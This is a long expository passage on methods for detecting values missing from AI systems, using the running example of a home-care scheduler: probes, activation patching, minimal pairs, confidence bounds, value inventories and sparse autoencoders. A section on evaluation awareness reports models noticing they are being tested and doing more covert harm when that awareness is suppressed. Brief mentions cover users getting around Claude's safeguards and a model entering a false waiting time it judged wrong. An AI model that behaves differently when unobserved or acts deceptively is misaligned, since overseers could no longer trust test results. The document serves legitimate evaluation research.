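Huang and Chang found that probe accuracy was a poor guide to which layers of a network affected its count of shapes. They ran the network on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape deleted, then patched the activations for the shared shape from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the count from one to two, although probes there decoded the count poorly. In the final layers, where probes decoded it with over 90% accuracy, the same patching changed nothing. The network was small and the images were artificial, but the result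 shows why probe accuracy can't be used to rank layers for intervention.

A null result from one small intervention in a very large model is weak evidence, because the model may well spread the same information over many neurons. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on single neurons that respond to French text. Removing one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

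To keep these claims apart, Shi and colleagues propose a scale with six levels. The last column applies it to the agency's model.

| Level | What researchers must show | For company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations | Some probe beats guessing |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear probe recovers company within an agreed error |
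| 3. Identification | They have found the feature's own direction | The direction is for company, not for being widowed |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | Schedules stay the same on reconstructed activations |
| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behavior by the claimed route | Removing company shortens visits because company no longer counts in the choice |
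| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts results that it was not fitted to | It predicts the schedule in a staff shortage nobody tested |

Establishing a concern, in the sense used here, requires evidence at level 5. Shi and colleagues warn that meeting one level does not necessarily mean meeting those below it. For example, a researcher can show that intervening on a direction changes behavior without showing that the direction is the model's own feature rather than a mixture of several.

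### Changing the notes

Minimal pairs test the model without examining its internals. The tester writes two notes that are identical except for one sentence, which is "Her daughter lives with her" in one and "She has had no visitors this month" in the other, and compares the schedules the model produces from them.

The tester needs a pair of notes for which company can change the schedule. In the scoring example, long visits lose 0.9 points on cost, because their cost score is 0.3 lower and cost has a weight of 3. They raise the company score by 0.7 for an isolated patient and, by assumption, not at all for a patient whose daughter lives with her. If company has a weight of 2, long visits gain 1.4 points for the isolated patient, more than the 0.9 they lose, so the two notes lead to different schedules. If company has a weight of 1, the gain is only 0.7, and both patients get short visits.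 The tester then sees no change and could easily report that the program gives company no weight.

The tester can solve this by varying the price of the long visits. With a weight of 1, the schedules differ whenever the gap in cost scores is below about 0.23, because 3 × 0.23 is just under 0.7. With a weight of 0, they never differ, however cheap the long visits become. The largest cost gap at which the sentence still changes the schedule therefore measures how much extra cost the model will accept for company, and the agency can compare that with how much it thinks the model should accept. With a real language model, the tester would also ask many times and record how the probability of each schedule changes, since it can change without altering which schedule is most likely.

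Together the three tests can separate the ways in which a value goes missing:

| Probe | Intervention | Minimal pairs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | No feature found to change | No change | The model has no concept of company, provided that other probes fail too |
| Succeeds | No change | No change | The model has the concept but gives it no weight |
| Succeeds | Small effect | Change only when long visits are nearly free | The concern has too little weight |
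| Succeeds | Effect in ordinary weeks only | Change in ordinary weeks only | The concern loses its weight in a shortage |
| Fails | No feature found to change | Change | The probe missed the concept, or the model responds to something that goes with company |
| Succeeds | No change | Change | The intervention was in the wrong place, or the rest of the network made up for it |
| Succeeds | Effect | No change | Other considerations outweighed company in every pair, or the intervention pushed the activations to values they never normally take |

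When the tests give conflicting results, a well-made minimal pair that changes the schedule is stronger evidence than a probe or an intervention that finds nothing, because it shows directly that the model responds to company, or at least to something in the sentence that differs between the two prompts.

### Turning "no change" into evidence

A test that finds no sign of a concern is weak evidence that the model lacks it, unless the test would have detected the concern if it were there. The first safeguard is a positive control, the same test run on a concern the model is known to have. Here the tester could replace "the wound has healed" with "the wound needs dressing every day". If the schedule doesn't account for that either, the test is broken, perhaps because the model isn't reading that part of the note.

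Medical need is an easy control, though, because it has the largest weight, and a test that detects a weight of 5 may miss a weight of 1. A stricter control is to train a copy of the model on schedules that give company the smallest weight the agency would care about, and run the same pairs on the copy. Plunkett and colleagues trained models with known weights, so such training is possible. If the pairs detect company in the copy but not in the original, that is evidence that the original gives company less weight than that.

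This requires the agency to state in advance the smallest effect worth finding. In the scoring example, long visits score higher for an isolated patient only if company has a weight of at least about 1.3. An agency that considers long visits right in that case should build pairs with the same cost gap and test whether the model gives company at least that weight. An agency can also state its threshold as a rate, such as "being isolated should change the schedule for at least 1 patient in 50".

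Then the tester can compute an upper bound on p, the share of cases like these in which the sentence about company would change the schedule. The chance that 300 independent pairs all show no change is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% at p = 1% and lower at any higher p. So if the tester runs 300 pairs and no schedule changes, p is below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives almost the same bound.

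| Independent pairs, none changed | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 300 pairs, the agency whose threshold was 1 in 50 can conclude that the model falls short of it. An agency with a threshold of 1 in 200 needs about 600 pairs.

The bound depends on the pairs being independent. If the tester wrote ten notes and produced 30 versions of each by changing names and streets, the 300 pairs may provide little more evidence than ten, and the bound for ten is 26%. Pairs in which nothing could have changed the schedule also add no evidence. If only 60 of the 300 involved a close choice, the tester has learned that p is below 4.9% among close choices, and the other 240 pairs only make the result look more precise.

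The bound also applies only to the kind of situation the tester sampled. Suppose staff shortages make up 4% of the agency's weeks and the tester draws pairs at random from a year's notes. About 12 of the 300 pairs will come from shortage weeks, and 12 pairs without a change give a bound of 22% for those weeks. There is no bound for situations that never came up, such as a flood or a new kind of patient. More pairs from the same notes would not provide one, because the calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. To get as tight a bound for shortages as for the whole sample, the tester has to write 300 pairs about shortages.

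### What minimal pairs find in current models

The largest recent study of this type is Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). They started from existing moral dilemmas, each a choice between keeping a rule, such as "Do not kill", and breaking it. They then had GPT-4o write variants that each changed one consideration, and checked the variants by hand. Some spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, others described the victims' suffering vividly, and others replaced strangers with family. This produced 302 dilemmas with up to three variants each. They put these to 22 language models, asking each question 60 times with different wordings and with the answers in both orders.

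Nearly every model moved toward breaking the rule when the variant gave it a reason to. Most of the shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people moved by similar amounts, but for different reasons:

| Change to the dilemma | Average shift in people |
|---|---|
| Strangers become family | 12.2 points |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points |
| Good consequences spelled out | 8.3 points |

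The order was different for most models, which responded most to spelled-out consequences. Some, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded most to suffering and family ties.

How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not predict whether it responded to the same changes in them. GPT-4o mini matched the human answers on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts across dilemmas correlated more strongly with people's when the variant added suffering (0.61, against 0.50 for GPT-4o mini) or consequences (0.52, against 0.40). GPT-4o mini did better when strangers became family. Most tests of a model's values use fixed scenarios, which can miss an omission because a model can give the expected answer without weighing the consideration that leads people to it.

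Sauter and Schirmer also used their pairs to intervene on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only model they tried this on. They averaged the differences in activations between each dilemma and its variant, giving more weight to the pairs that had shifted the model most. Subtracting the resulting direction cancelled the shift, and adding it made the shift larger, while scores on general benchmarks fell by 1 to 3 points. A home-care tester could build a company direction from note pairs in the same way and avoid the problem of a probe that relies on the wrong features.

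They concede that their study has no control for morally irrelevant changes, which is a serious gap. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested such changes on the same set of dilemmas and on a set of easy cases in which one action is clearly right. Before each case they put a short, unrelated story and then the word "Later". A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out stories about events that might excuse someone from a duty, such as a death in the family.

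Shaw and colleagues found that unpleasant stories made all four models they tested less likely to follow the rule. Their headline figure is an average drop of more than 30% in rule-following probability compared with no story, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the easy cases. That model is an outlier, since every kind of story made it follow rules less, even pleasant ones. Compared with a neutral story, unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most a little over 10% for any model. GPT-4.1, by far the largest model, was affected less, and several of the effects on it were not statistically significant. Pictures had a similar but weaker effect on the two small models tested with them.

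The irrelevant stories, like Sauter and Schirmer's variants, pushed models toward breaking the rule. A variant that adds terrified screams to a dilemma also adds an unpleasant tone, so some of its effect may come from the tone rather than from concern for the person screaming. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results can't be subtracted from each other. But since a story about a bad smell can produce a shift of 10 points, a shift of 5 to 15 points isn't enough by itself to show such concern.

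The note about the patient without visitors has the same problem, because it is sadder than the one about the daughter. The tester therefore needs a second set of pairs that differ in tone but not in company, such as "the garden is in full bloom" against "a storm has flattened the garden". Only the difference between the two sets' effects can be attributed to company. If the company sentence moves the probability of long visits by 12 points and the garden sentence moves it by 10, company accounts for about 2 points.

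Noise also weakens a null result. Suppose the schedule changes in 30 of 300 company pairs and 24 of 300 garden pairs. The difference is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +7, so the tester can't rule out that company changes the schedule for 1 patient in 15. If the model never changed its schedule by accident, the same number of pairs would have set a limit of 1 in 100. Averaging many runs of each pair removes some of this noise, but not the part that comes from the tone of the notes.

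### Hidden or absent

Even if all three tests come back negative with good controls, the model may still contain the concern in a form that none of them detects. The agency's model might once have given weight to company, and later training on cost might have suppressed that concern without erasing it. This matters in practice because a few examples may bring back a suppressed concern, on purpose or by accident, while an absent one has to be taught.

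Researchers face the same question when they use unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. A model that no longer answers questions about it may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it. A relearning test gives the model a small amount of new training and measures how quickly the ability returns. To test for the concern for company this way, the tester would train the model on 20 schedules that nurses have corrected, then check whether company now affects its choices on other notes. Those notes must be quite different from the 20 examples, or the model may just be copying what it has learned from them.

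Fast relearning means little without a comparison, because a model that already represents sadness and family may quickly learn a concern for company even if it never had one. The best comparison is a model trained from the start on data without the material in question. If 20 schedules restore the concern in the agency's model, but the comparison model needs 2,000 to learn it, the agency's model very likely had the concern all along. If both need 2,000, there is no sign that it did.

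A model trained without the material can also be used to check the other tests. If a probe for company scores just as well on this comparison model, it is detecting something other than the concept. But training such a model is expensive, and no filter can remove everything. Company comes up in novels, recipes and obituaries, often without the word, and a large model might piece the concept together from what remains. The comparison works best for narrow concepts and small models, so it would suit the agency's old scheduler better than a general-purpose language model.

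A concern can also show up in a test and nowhere else. In early December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report on its testing of models before release. According to a Chinese news article on the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of the runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without acting on it. More relevant here is Anthropic's finding, reported in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), that in 43% of its audit transcripts for the model, internal evidence connected awareness of being tested to a specific choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way those choices moved, or how far.

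In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described experiments at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made it do more covert harm, and adding that awareness made it do less.

If models behave better when they seem to be under test, a model that gives isolated patients long visits during the test might not do so in normal use. A model that ignores them even when it has reason to think someone is checking is unlikely to attend to them otherwise, so evidence that a model doesn't value company is more reliable than evidence that it does. The tester can hide the edited notes among real ones in the agency's normal workload and see whether the sentence about visitors has the same effect there. With access to the activations, the tester can also weaken the model's awareness of being tested, as Apollo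 Research did, and run the same pairs.

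## Can a list of human values serve as a checklist?

The agency's tester could check whether the system considered company only because somebody had thought of it. An inventory, or list of values used as a checklist, might supply concerns that nobody at the agency would think of. The tester would work down the list, write pairs of notes for each entry, and record which entries never change a schedule. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have compiled several lists that could be used this way, mostly for other purposes.

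### What the main inventories contain

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz started from needs that every human group has to meet, such as survival and cooperation, and proposed ten basic values that serve them. They include security, benevolence, tradition and stimulation (the wish for novelty and challenge). Schwartz checked the list against surveys in many countries, and a later version has 19 values. An older list by Milton Rokeach has 36.

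Moral foundations theory covers only moral judgment. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed it by looking for moral concerns that recur across cultures. Its current form has six pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation, and liberty and oppression. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer et al., 2025) uses these pairs to label German texts in which somebody supports a demand by appealing to a moral value. Care and harm account for 38% of the labels, and authority and subversion for 5%. A tester who drew cases at random from such texts would rarely test whether a model respects authority.

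Language models have produced much longer lists. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 name the values, rights and duties that bear on each of 31,000 situations. People had typed these situations into the public demo of an earlier model built to make moral judgments. The dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries, many of them repeats. Three crowdworkers checked each entry in a 10% sample and unanimously approved 91% of those entries.

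Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, began with 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgment than on fact, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the values that Claude's answers expressed and those that users stated outright.

| Inventory | Different entries | Source | What it lists |
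|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's basic values | 10, later 19 | Theory, checked by surveys | What people say guides their lives |
| Moral foundations | 6 pairs | Theory, checked by questionnaires | What people base moral judgments on |
| ValuePrism | 4,200 values, 4,600 rights, 12,800 duties | GPT-4, checked by crowdworkers | What a model suggests people might care about |
| Values in the Wild, Claude | 3,307 | Claude's labels on Claude's answers | What a model's answers express |
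| Values in the Wild, users | 2,483 | Claude's labels on users' messages | What users say they value |

A list of the values a model expresses can't by itself reveal which values it lacks, because a value the model never expresses won't be on the list. "Elderly welfare" is one of the 3,307 values listed for Claude, but that shows only that Claude sometimes appealed to it in conversation. Claude also labeled the values, so any value it can't recognize would be missing from both its answers and the list.

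A list of AI values can expose gaps in lists of human values. Huang and colleagues found that their list had an equivalent for every value in Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists, but that few of the human frameworks they examined had entries like "logical coherence".

### Counting what people and models mention

The simplest way to use a list of values is to count how often people and models mention each one. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, did this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Ten language models judged the same dilemmas and gave reasons, as the human commenters had. A classifier extracted 3,783 value expressions from both sets of reasons, and software and five annotators reduced them to 60 values.

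The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions. People's top ten included nine of the same values but made up only 35.2% of their mentions. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Inclusivity, convenience and communication had the largest gaps among the values that models mentioned less than people did.

Some of this contrast comes from the study's design. Each model answered a dilemma as many times as there were human comments on it, but thirty answers from one model are closer to one person answering thirty times than to thirty people commenting. The models could also express more values than they did without prompting. When Russo and colleagues added to the prompt values that people tend to raise on a topic, the models' answers became 13.1% more diverse in their values and much closer to the human ones. A low count is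 a good reason to test an entry on the list, but it doesn't show that the model lacks that value.

### Philosophers' criteria and models' criteria

General values are too imprecise to be a good checklist for a particular case. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write criteria for a good answer to each of 1,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma has 20 to 49 criteria, 23 on average, which a second expert reviewed. About 39% of the criteria are about identifying relevant considerations. The others cover the clarity and logic of the reasoning, and whether the advice is helpful and harmless.

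Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. An answer earns credit for meeting positive criteria and for not meeting negative ones.

The scores look like evidence of widespread omissions. The written reasoning of 14 models satisfied between 32.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 69.1% (Qwen3-235B) of the criteria about identifying considerations. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not consider the patients.

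Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the models knew much of what they had left out. They gave models the philosophers' task, which was to write at least 20 criteria for judging an answer to the dilemma. GPT-OSS-120B then took each philosopher's criterion and decided whether anything in the model's list made the same underlying point. On 100 randomly chosen dilemmas, the lists captured far more of the human criteria, by weight, than the same models' ordinary answers satisfied:

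| Model | Ordinary answer | Model's own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The bottom rows are a reason for caution, because the lists from LLaMA 3.2 3B, a tiny model, did nearly as well as those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either this moral knowledge is very common or the comparison is easy to pass. A vague entry such as "considers everyone affected" might count as capturing several specific human criteria. A useful control would compare each philosopher's list with a model's list for a different dilemma, since any matches would be due to vagueness. Longer lists also have an advantage, and in another sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma while the philosophers wrote about 23.

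Zhu and Lazar also counted what each side had that the other lacked. For this they chose the 100 dilemmas in which the most human criteria seemed to have no counterpart in the models' lists, which favors the philosophers. A criterion counted as unique to one side only if two checks agreed:

- **Similarity.** Software converted each criterion into a series of numbers, so that sentences with similar content get similar numbers. Zhu and Lazar merged criteria on the same side whose similarity was above 0.70, then looked for those with no counterpart above 0.70 on the other side.
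- **Reading.** GPT-5.4 read both complete lists, without seeing the results of the similarity check, and picked out the criteria that it judged to be on only one of them.

The checks agreed on 2,542 human-only criteria and 5,748 model-only ones. These totals combine comparisons with eleven models, so a human criterion that all eleven lacked counts eleven times. On average, for each model and dilemma, the model lacked about 2.3 of the philosopher's criteria, and the philosopher lacked about 5.2 of the model's.

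The matching has several weaknesses. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that two sentences can be close in wording but differ in moral content, or the reverse. Across all 500 public dilemmas, similarity alone left 46.5% of the philosophers' considerations without a match, while GPT-OSS-120B's reading had left only 11 to 16% of the criteria uncaptured by the three large models. Requiring both checks to agree also drops every criterion that only one of them found. GPT-5.4 also judged a comparison that included its own lists, which came out best, with 741 unique criteria against 167 for the philosophers.

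The kinds of criteria matter more than the totals. About 45% of the model-only criteria concern practical wisdom or framing, such as whether the answer connects its reasoning to its conclusion. Zhu and Lazar grant that some of these may not be moral considerations. Without that category, the models lead 3,189 to 2,000. The philosophers had slightly more criteria about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878), and more about relationships and trust.

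In one dilemma, a journalist must decide whether to write a retrospective about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher's list included the possibility that the other band members are blameless, and only GPT-5.4's included the possibility that the journalist, a lifelong fan, is biased, so a tester with just one of the lists would have benefited from the other.

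### Known, noticed and weighed

If these results are roughly right, a model can know about a consideration without mentioning it. Its answer to a dilemma, like a person's, follows a line of argument and leaves things out. So if the home-care model explains a schedule without mentioning loneliness, a tester learns little about whether it has the concept.

A model can mention a consideration without letting it affect its decision. If asked to write criteria for a good schedule, the agency's model would very likely include loneliness, but it might still choose the short visits. OLMo similarly judged that entering a false waiting time was wrong and then entered it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the general risk as a "facsimile problem", a term from earlier work. A model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable moral commitments. So a model's own list is a good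 source of things to test, but it can't replace the tests.

A model also has to notice that a consideration is present in a particular case. The *MoReBench* dilemmas make this easy because they were written to pose a moral question. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens without that help. Six language models and members of the public had to name the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them and reach a judgment. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

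On 12 cases from published datasets, four of the six models named the relevant features significantly better than the public did, and none did significantly worse on any of the five skills compared. The researchers then built 12 new cases from unpublished everyday stories, removing morally loaded words and leaving the relevant features among irrelevant details. On these, three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at naming the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop. Under the fitted statistical model, people would prefer its answer to the human one in about 53% of comparisons on the published cases and about 41% on the new ones.

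Published cases make it easier to notice which value is at stake, because they leave out irrelevant details, use words like "steal" and "lie", and end with a choice. A nurse's note does none of this. It might mention a new prescription, a broken boiler, a cat, and a neighbor who used to come on Sundays, and the model has to notice that the neighbor matters.

The study is small, and its cases are all about personal relationships. The researchers picked the best of several human answers for each case, which made the comparison harder for the models. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people even on the new cases, and much stronger models have since replaced all six that were tested. So the study is weak evidence that current models overlook what matters, but better evidence that polished cases can hide this failure. Zhu and Lazar say that a model could write excellent criteria and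 still fail in messier settings.

### From an entry to a test

Lists of human values usually describe each value in a word or two, so the tester has to decide how specifically to interpret it. Under moral foundations theory, keeping someone company would fall under "care", along with dressing wounds and relieving pain. A model that gives weight to wounds but none to loneliness could pass a test of "care".

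Zhu and Lazar show how much this choice matters. Under *MoReBench*'s instructions, criteria should reflect what most good answers would include, but a check by two models found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow. One criterion was whether the answer describes the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The replacement was whether the answer addresses the importance of the therapist's recommendation. After the rewrites, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and nearly all of the rise came from the rewritten criteria.

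That may be fairer to the models, since a good answer needn't mention precedent. But it makes omissions harder to detect, because a model that never takes precedent into account now passes.

Specific entries are more revealing, but there are thousands of them. Huang and colleagues grouped their 3,307 entries into 266 clusters, so a tester could try a few from each cluster. This saves work but can miss a value the model lacks. If a cluster has ten entries and the model lacks one, testing three at random will include the missing one only 30% of the time.

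Next, the tester needs situations in which the entry should change a decision. ValuePrism helps because it attaches every value to a situation and records whether the value supports or opposes the action. Sorensen and colleagues trained a model on it, Kaleido, that does the same for new situations. Given "Leticia kisses Marco", Kaleido rates health as hardly relevant. If the words "when he is sick" are added, it rates health as relevant and opposed to the kiss. These two versions are close to a ready-made minimal pair, and a tester could draft thousands of pairs this way.

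People would still have to check the drafts, because Kaleido's relevance scores correlate at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who find a value relevant. The best check is to give people the same pair and see whether their choice changes. If it doesn't, a model whose choice also stays the same may not be missing anything. Kilov and colleagues' work suggests that the final pairs should read like ordinary notes, with no moral vocabulary and with the important sentence surrounded by others. Each entry then needs the same controls for tone and sensitivity as the entry for company.

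Lists of values also contain entries that should have little or no weight. Only 8% of the people whom Sorensen and colleagues surveyed agreed that tenants might owe their landlord a tip out of gratitude. Huang and colleagues found "dominance" and "amorality" among the values in Claude's conversations, and treated them as signs that users had got around Claude's safeguards. Giving an entry no weight is an omission only if people want that entry to count.

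### False alarms

Suppose the tester tests each of Claude's 3,307 values with 300 pairs and flags every value for which no pair changes the schedule. Suppose ten of the values have no weight, and each of the others has enough weight to change the schedule in 1 pair out of 100. Each of the others then has a 4.9% chance of producing no change in 300 pairs. The tester would therefore flag about 162 values by mistake along with the ten real omissions, and only about 6% of the flags would be right.

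This problem affects ordinary statistics too. Sorensen and colleagues ran 32 tests for differences between demographic groups in how people responded to ValuePrism, and two were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 1.6 on average. Neither result remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Huang and colleagues used the same correction, so they counted an association as significant only if it was at least 4.33 standard deviations from what chance would predict, instead of about 2.

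With a Bonferroni correction, the home-care tester would need 1,105 pairs per entry, or about 3.7 million in all. Retesting takes fewer pairs. The first round takes about 990,000. Running 300 new pairs for each of the 172 flagged entries adds about 52,000 and leaves roughly eight false alarms, and a third round would probably leave none.

Retesting removes only errors due to chance. If every pair for an entry shares a flaw, such as a cost gap too large for any reasonable concern to overcome, new pairs of the same kind will produce the same false alarm. The tester has to fix the pairs, and people's own choices on them are the best guide to which ones are flawed.

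### What is on nobody's list

The most serious objection to inventories is that they leave out values too, and a tester who works through a list will never test for the missing ones. Yudkowsky worries in *Value is Fragile* about values too familiar to notice, which have "faded further into the invisible background", and people who write inventories can miss these values too.

Schwartz's ten values give the checklist idea some support. Stimulation roughly covers boredom, the value that Yudkowsky's first imagined mind lacks. But none of the ten requires that a feeling of discovery come from a real discovery, or that anyone be there to enjoy it, and survey designers would be unlikely to ask about either. A longer list may include a word that seems to fit, such as "authenticity", the value users stated most often in the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied. But it came up most in tasks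 involving marketing, fiction and career materials.

Asking people what a list of values is missing doesn't measure the gaps well. When Sorensen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to add any value, right or duty that GPT-4 had missed, they got a suggestion only 0.35% of the time. They then asked about 600 other people, all in the United States, whether a perspective of theirs was missing, and they said yes 30% of the time. The 30% is probably too high, since many of these people didn't say what was missing or gave an answer that didn't fit the categories. The 0.35% is probably too low, because the workers struggled to think of anything to add, as one would expect if people take the missing values for granted.

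Comparing two lists of values gives another way to estimate how many values are missing from them. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark a first catch, return it to the lake, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one list has 40 values, another has 30, and 20 are on both. The second list includes half of the first list's values. If it also includes half of all values, the total is 60. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two lengths divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 20. Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different values, so about ten are on neither.

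The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a value no more likely to be on the other. Suppose there are 100 values. Independent lists of 40 and 30 would share about 12. But if both authors grew up in the same culture, they will tend to include and forget the same values, and their lists might share 20. The estimate then falls to 60. Since the two lists contain 50 different values between them, the tester believes that ten are missing when 50 are.

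The existing inventories are open to this error. About 83% of the philosophers behind *MoReBench* live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. ValuePrism's situations are in English, and the annotators who judged its coverage were all in the United States. Using a language model to write the second list increases the risk, since the model learned from text by the same people, possibly including the first list. A value that people rarely write down will be rare in both lists.

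The estimate also depends on how the tester decides whether two entries are the same. The philosophers averaged 23 criteria per dilemma, and GPT-5.4 averaged 36. If the model's list includes 88% of the human one, the formula gives a total of about 41 considerations, with two on neither list. If it includes only 53.5%, the share matched by similarity alone across all 500 dilemmas, the total is about 67, with 21 on neither list.

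The best second list therefore comes from people who are likely to notice different things, such as patients instead of philosophers, or care workers in a country where most old people live with their children. Their list would probably overlap less with the first, which would raise the estimate. Even then, the estimate would leave out values that both groups take for granted.

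## Can a list of the model's own concepts show what is missing?

An inventory can leave out whatever its writers took for granted, but researchers can also build a list from the model itself by working out which concepts it represents. The home-care tester would then check whether companionship is among the concepts in the agency's model.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a list as a foundation for safety claims, such as that a model will never deliberately deceive. Testing examples can't give confidence in a claim like that, because the next input may be unlike all of them. If researchers could go through every feature in a model, they could make claims such as "no feature in this model does X". Elhage and colleagues also hoped that a full list would help with "unknown unknowns", the problems nobody has thought to test for.

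Superposition makes it hard to list a model's features, because the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If every neuron stood for one feature, researchers could simply list the neurons. Because the directions overlap, they have to find the features first, and they don't know how many there are. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people whom the training text presumably mentions less than once in a million tokens (words or parts of words). A model might have a feature for each of them.

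An incomplete list of a model's features can still reveal a hidden bad goal, because the goal only has to appear on it once. The list is much less useful for showing that a value is missing. For example, the claim that a model has no feature for company is about every feature in the model, so a list supports it only if the list is complete or nearly so.

### How researchers build the list

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a latent. For one token, with activations x, it works like this:

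1. **Encoding.** For each latent i, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The result, fᵢ(x), is how active the latent is.
2. **Reconstruction.** Each latent also has a direction dᵢ, a list of numbers as long as x. The autoencoder multiplies every direction by its latent's activity and adds them up, along with a constant b, to get x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …
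3. **Training.** The training process adjusts the weights, constants and directions over a large amount of text to make a loss as small as possible.
4. **Labeling.** Researchers collect the passages on which a latent is most active, and they or a language model write a short description of what those passages share.

The loss in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, is the average over tokens of

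‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active latent and so pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. Multiplying by ‖dᵢ‖ stops it from dodging the penalty with tiny activities and very long directions.

The penalty makes the autoencoder drop faint concepts. Suppose a single concept is present with strength a, and its latent has activity f and a direction of length 1. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a concept of strength 1 gets an activity of 0.75, and a concept of strength 0.2 gets none. Some newer autoencoders keep a fixed number of the most active latents instead of penalizing activity. This avoids shrinking the activities, but a faint concept still drops out whenever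 enough others are stronger.

### What the dictionaries of 2024 left out

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, and they checked whether it had latents for things the model knew. To test for Richard Feynman, for example, they gave the model the phrase "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Sonnet describe them. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions singled out Feynman.

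Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often the concept appears in text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. About 12 million of the dictionary's 34 million latents were live, so a concept had an even chance if it appeared slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live latents to have an even chance.

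A concept without its own latent may still be in the reconstruction as a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. A model might likewise represent companionship through "lives alone" and "nobody has phoned", and a tester who searched the labels for companionship or loneliness would miss it.

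Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested what a larger dictionary adds to a smaller one by moving latents from the larger into the smaller and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the latent duplicated it. On the language model GPT-2 Small, every doubling from 768 to 12,288 latents added some that carried new information. Shi and colleagues report one comparison in which adding all the new latents cut the error by about 10%.

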